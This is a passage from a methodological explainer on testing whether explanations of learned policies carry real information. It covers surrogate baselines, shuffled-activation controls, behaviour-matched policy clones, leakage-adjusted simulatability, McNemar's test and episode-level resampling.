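An explainer built on a language model with eight billion parameters has advantages over a small decision tree that don't come from access to the policy's activations. The most closely matched surrogate is a copy of the explainer with the same starting weights, examples and amount of training, but which receives the state instead of the activations.

Computation is harder to match. A small explainer that reads a large policy's activations benefits from the computation that produced them, which a surrogate of the explainer's size can't repeat. One solution is to train surrogates of several sizes and check, as with stronger readers, whether the gain disappears as the surrogates grow.

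Prior knowledge includes the explainer's starting weights, because a model closely related to the policy can read the policy's activations more easily than an unrelated model can. When a model explains itself, a second model should explain both the first model and itself. Binder and colleagues used a similar design when they had Llama and GPT-4o predict each other. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) applies this design to explanations. The first model predicted its own explanations better than the second model did, and the second predicted its own better than the first model's.

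### Change the activations

If a gain comes from what this policy computes, it should shrink when the policy's activations are replaced with activations from another source. An investigator can do this in several ways.

One control replaces the policy's activations with those of another policy that plays equally well, to check whether the explainer was only using a description of the board. Another uses activations from an untrained copy of the network. For both, the investigator should train a new explainer on the substitute activations. An explainer trained on the original activations might fail on the substitutes only because their format is unfamiliar.

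Shuffling pairs each state with the activations from a different state. Any gain that remains must come from something other than the match between state and activations, such as the extra parameters that process the activations. A more selective shuffle swaps activations only between states in which the policy chose the same action. If the gain remains under this shuffle but disappears under the ordinary one, the explainer probably learned little from the activations beyond which action the policy chose.

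Li and colleagues propose a further test for verbalizers, using inputs on which the target model and the verbalizer give different answers when each works alone. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably using information from them. This is a good design because a verbalizer that relies on its own knowledge will not give the target's answer. The test still needs the shuffled activations as a control, since any disturbance might make the verbalizer change its answer.

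### Ask the explanation to tell matched policies apart

Behaviour-matched policies are the most direct test, because the investigator knows in advance how well a surrogate can do. The investigator takes two policies that agree in every recorded state but differ in a new one, picks one at random, gives a reader its explanation, and asks what that policy will do in the new state. Any surrogate fitted to the records will be right half the time on average, for the reason given in the key-and-door example. If the reader uses the explanations to predict correctly for 15 out of 20 independent pairs, chance is an unlikely cause (p is about 0.04).

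Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show how to find such policies. In their task, a simulated taxi must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used the program Storm to calculate an optimal policy, then cloned it 100 times from different random starting weights. For each clone, they traced every state it could reach, including all the random places where a passenger might appear. This catches rare differences that sampled episodes could miss. In 82 of the clones, the reachable states and the actions taken in them were identical, and the taxi always finished its five jobs.

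The clones differed inside. When Gross and colleagues ranked the ten input features by their gradients, many of the 82 had different rankings. Five of the clones also behaved differently once the taxi had to complete more jobs:

| Clone | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
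| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The figures give the probability of completing all the jobs. Nobody could have predicted the order of the clones from their behaviour on five jobs, so the order would make a good target for an explanation. Gross and colleagues suggest that such divergence could be an objective criterion for judging explanations, but they leave the link between rankings and failures to future work. One reason to doubt that link is that every ranking they print puts a feature called "done" first. This is apparently a flag for the end of the episode, and it presumably doesn't change while the taxi is driving. A feature can have a large gradient without ever affecting what the policy does.

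A fair version of the test would use many of the 82 clones, since five could end up in the right order by chance. The developers would have to finish the explainer before anyone ran the clones on six jobs or more.

When matched policies agree in every possible state, the explanation must predict what happens after someone edits or retrains the network. For example, an explainer could examine the two students in the unlearning experiment by Lee and colleagues and predict which will relearn Korean faster.

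### Keep the answer out of the explanation

An explanation that names the action lets a reader predict it even if the stated reason is nonsense. Researchers call this leakage.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that adjusts for it. A language model, the simulator, tries to predict the policy's output three times, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. For each case $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The score is

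$$\mathrm{LAS}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}}d_i+\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{not leaking}}d_i\right)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of leaking and non-leaking cases. Taking the average within each group first stops the larger group from dominating.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. Those 90 raise accuracy by 10 points on their cases, and the other 10 lower it by 20 points on theirs. The ordinary gain is 7 points, but the LAS score is −5 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

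Hase and colleagues found this pattern in practice. One system explained its answers about whether one sentence follows from another. Given these explanations, the simulator was right 93.7% of the time, but the LAS score was −15.8. Another system wrote each explanation to fit an answer it had already chosen. With those explanations, the simulator was right 99.97% of the time, but the LAS score was only 4.3, with a 95% margin of about 4 points. People's ratings of the explanations followed leakage more closely than they followed anything else in the study, so ratings can't replace the adjustment.

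The score becomes unreliable when nearly every explanation leaks, because the few that don't still determine half of it. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the explanations people wrote for the same questions leak, so each of the other 3% has about 32 times the weight of a leaking one. Whether an explanation is classed as leaking also depends on the simulator. When three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves, they found leakage in 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classed as not leaking.

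Even when the outputs are renamed, an explanation can score well without containing any information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the language model had to learn what each label meant. They then added a deliberately empty explanation, which only linked each label to its original name. It scored higher than every real method they compared it with. They recommend including one in any test with renamed outputs.

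### Train with explanations and test without them

A simpler remedy is to withhold explanations during the test. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) train two student models to imitate a teacher model. Both learn from the same inputs and the teacher's outputs, but one also gets an explanation with each example. In the test, both see only new inputs. The explanations can help only by teaching the student something that applies to those new inputs, so an explanation that merely encodes each answer should be useless.

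In one experiment, a teacher model judged whether film reviews were positive, and each explanation highlighted 10% of a review's words. In one training method, the student learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words. In another, it learned to predict both the teacher's answer and which words were highlighted. One control highlighted random words. Another encoded the answer by highlighting the first tenth of the review for positive and the second tenth for negative.

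The table gives the percentage of new reviews on which the student agreed with the teacher. BERT is a pretrained language model, and the BiLSTM is a smaller network with an older design. The BERT students used the attention method, and the BiLSTM used the other method.

| Words highlighted in training | BERT, 1,000 examples | BERT, 2,000 examples | Smaller network, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
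| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Code for the answer | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| The teacher's attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 |

For these BERT students, the code hurt performance and the teacher's attention helped most. In the smaller network, integrated gradients raised the score by 7.7 points over no highlighting, but random words raised it by 4.7 and the code by 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the code doesn't outperform the control without explanations, but in the smaller network it did. Most of the gain from integrated gradients probably came from having a second task to learn, so a fair comparison should measure a real explanation against random explanations in the same format as well as against none.

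The benefit also depended on the amount of data. In a question-answering task, explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000, but gave no benefit with 16,000. The same explanation can look valuable or worthless depending on the dataset size, so the investigator should repeat the comparison at several sizes.

An "explanation" that listed all the teacher's weights would pass this test perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by allowing only formats that people can read and using students whose architecture differs from the teacher's. The test also can't assess an explanation meant for a single decision, since the student never sees an explanation for the case it must predict.

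They tried the same design with 30 people, who read 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher's answers to 20 without explanations. The teacher was wrong on half of the reviews, so that participants couldn't succeed just by judging the review themselves. Average accuracy was 68% after explanations from LIME, 69% after attention and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with about ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

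### Score the same states in pairs

The final step is to decide whether a gain could be luck. In an invented example, an investigator tests the best surrogate in 400 independent states, both alone and aided by an explanation.

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aided predictor right | 290 | 46 |
| Aided predictor wrong | 22 | 42 |

The aided predictor is right in 336 states (84%) and the surrogate in 312 (78%), a gain of six points. In 332 states they are both right or both wrong, so those states don't favour either. The evidence lies in the other 68. If the explanation made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either predictor, and we would expect about 34 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

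$$\chi^2=\frac{(46-22)^2}{46+22}=\frac{576}{68}\approx 8.5$$

A value this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 10 points. If the investigator had compared 84% with 78% as if they came from separate sets of states, p would be about 0.03. Pairing the results by state gives a more precise answer because it removes the variation between easy and hard states.

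Li and colleagues use McNemar's test in this way and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With six baselines, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.008. The correction matters if the investigator would claim success when the explanation beats any one baseline. It isn't necessary if the claim is that the explanation beats all six, because that claim fails if any one comparison fails.

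### Don't test only where the surrogate fails

States where the surrogate disagrees with the policy are the most informative, since an explanation can't improve on a prediction that is already right. But testing only on those states guarantees that the surrogate scores 0%, so the aided predictor can't do worse. In the invented example, the surrogate is wrong in 88 states, and the aided predictor is right in 46 of them. Its gain would be 52 percentage points on these states alone, compared with six across all states.

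Even a useless predictor looks good on such a selection. If the policy has two actions, a coin toss would be right in half of the 88 states, and a predictor that always predicts the opposite of the surrogate would be right in all 88, although it would be right in only 22% of the full set.

The ordinary states provide the missing half of the result. In the 312 states where the surrogate is right, the aided predictor is wrong in 22, a loss of about 7 points. Weighting the two groups by their size brings back the overall figure:

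$$0.22\times 52.3-0.78\times 7.1\approx 6$$

An investigator can therefore over-sample states where the surrogate and the policy disagree, as long as the report gives separate results for agreements and disagreements as well as the weighted total. Another option is to choose states where several surrogates disagree with one another, before checking what the policy does there. This finds difficult states, but the baseline surrogate won't necessarily fail in them. Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling the policy's mistakes at the task. This lowers the score of a predictor that relies only on knowledge of the task, but a surrogate that has learned the policy's mistakes can still predict them.

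### Count episodes and policies, not moves

McNemar's test assumes that the states are independent, but consecutive states in an episode rarely are. If the surrogate misjudges which route the robot will take, it may be wrong for the next ten moves, all for the same reason. In the extreme case, the robot that always starts in the same corner repeats the same eight decisions in every episode.

Suppose the 400 invented states came from 20 episodes with 20 states each. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, between two states in the same episode, of the difference between the predictors' scores. With $m$ states in each episode, the variance of the average gain grows by a factor of

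$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the factor is 6.7, and the 400 states provide only as much information as about 60 independent ones. The gain is still six points, but its confidence interval now runs from about −4 to 16, so we can no longer conclude from the same data that the explanation helped.

The investigator usually doesn't know $\rho$ but can resample whole episodes instead. They draw 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keep all the states in each. They calculate the gain, repeat the process several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling whole episodes preserves the correlation between states within each episode, but the method becomes unreliable with only a few episodes.

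The unit to resample depends on the claim. Resampling episodes supports a conclusion about one policy. A claim that a method explains policies of a certain type requires resampling many separately trained policies. The explainer and the surrogate also vary with their random starting weights, and results vary with who or what reads the explanation. In the main comparison by Poché and colleagues, three language models made slightly better predictions with explanations, while a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, made worse ones.

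Testing only a few policies limits how strong the evidence can be. With five, the investigator has only five results, each showing whether the explanation helped or hurt and by how much. If the explanation had no effect, a gain would be as likely as a loss of the same size for each policy, so all 32 possible patterns of gains and losses would be equally likely. Even if the explanation helped with all five policies, a two-sided test would give p = 2/32, or about 0.06, however many moves the investigator recorded from each.
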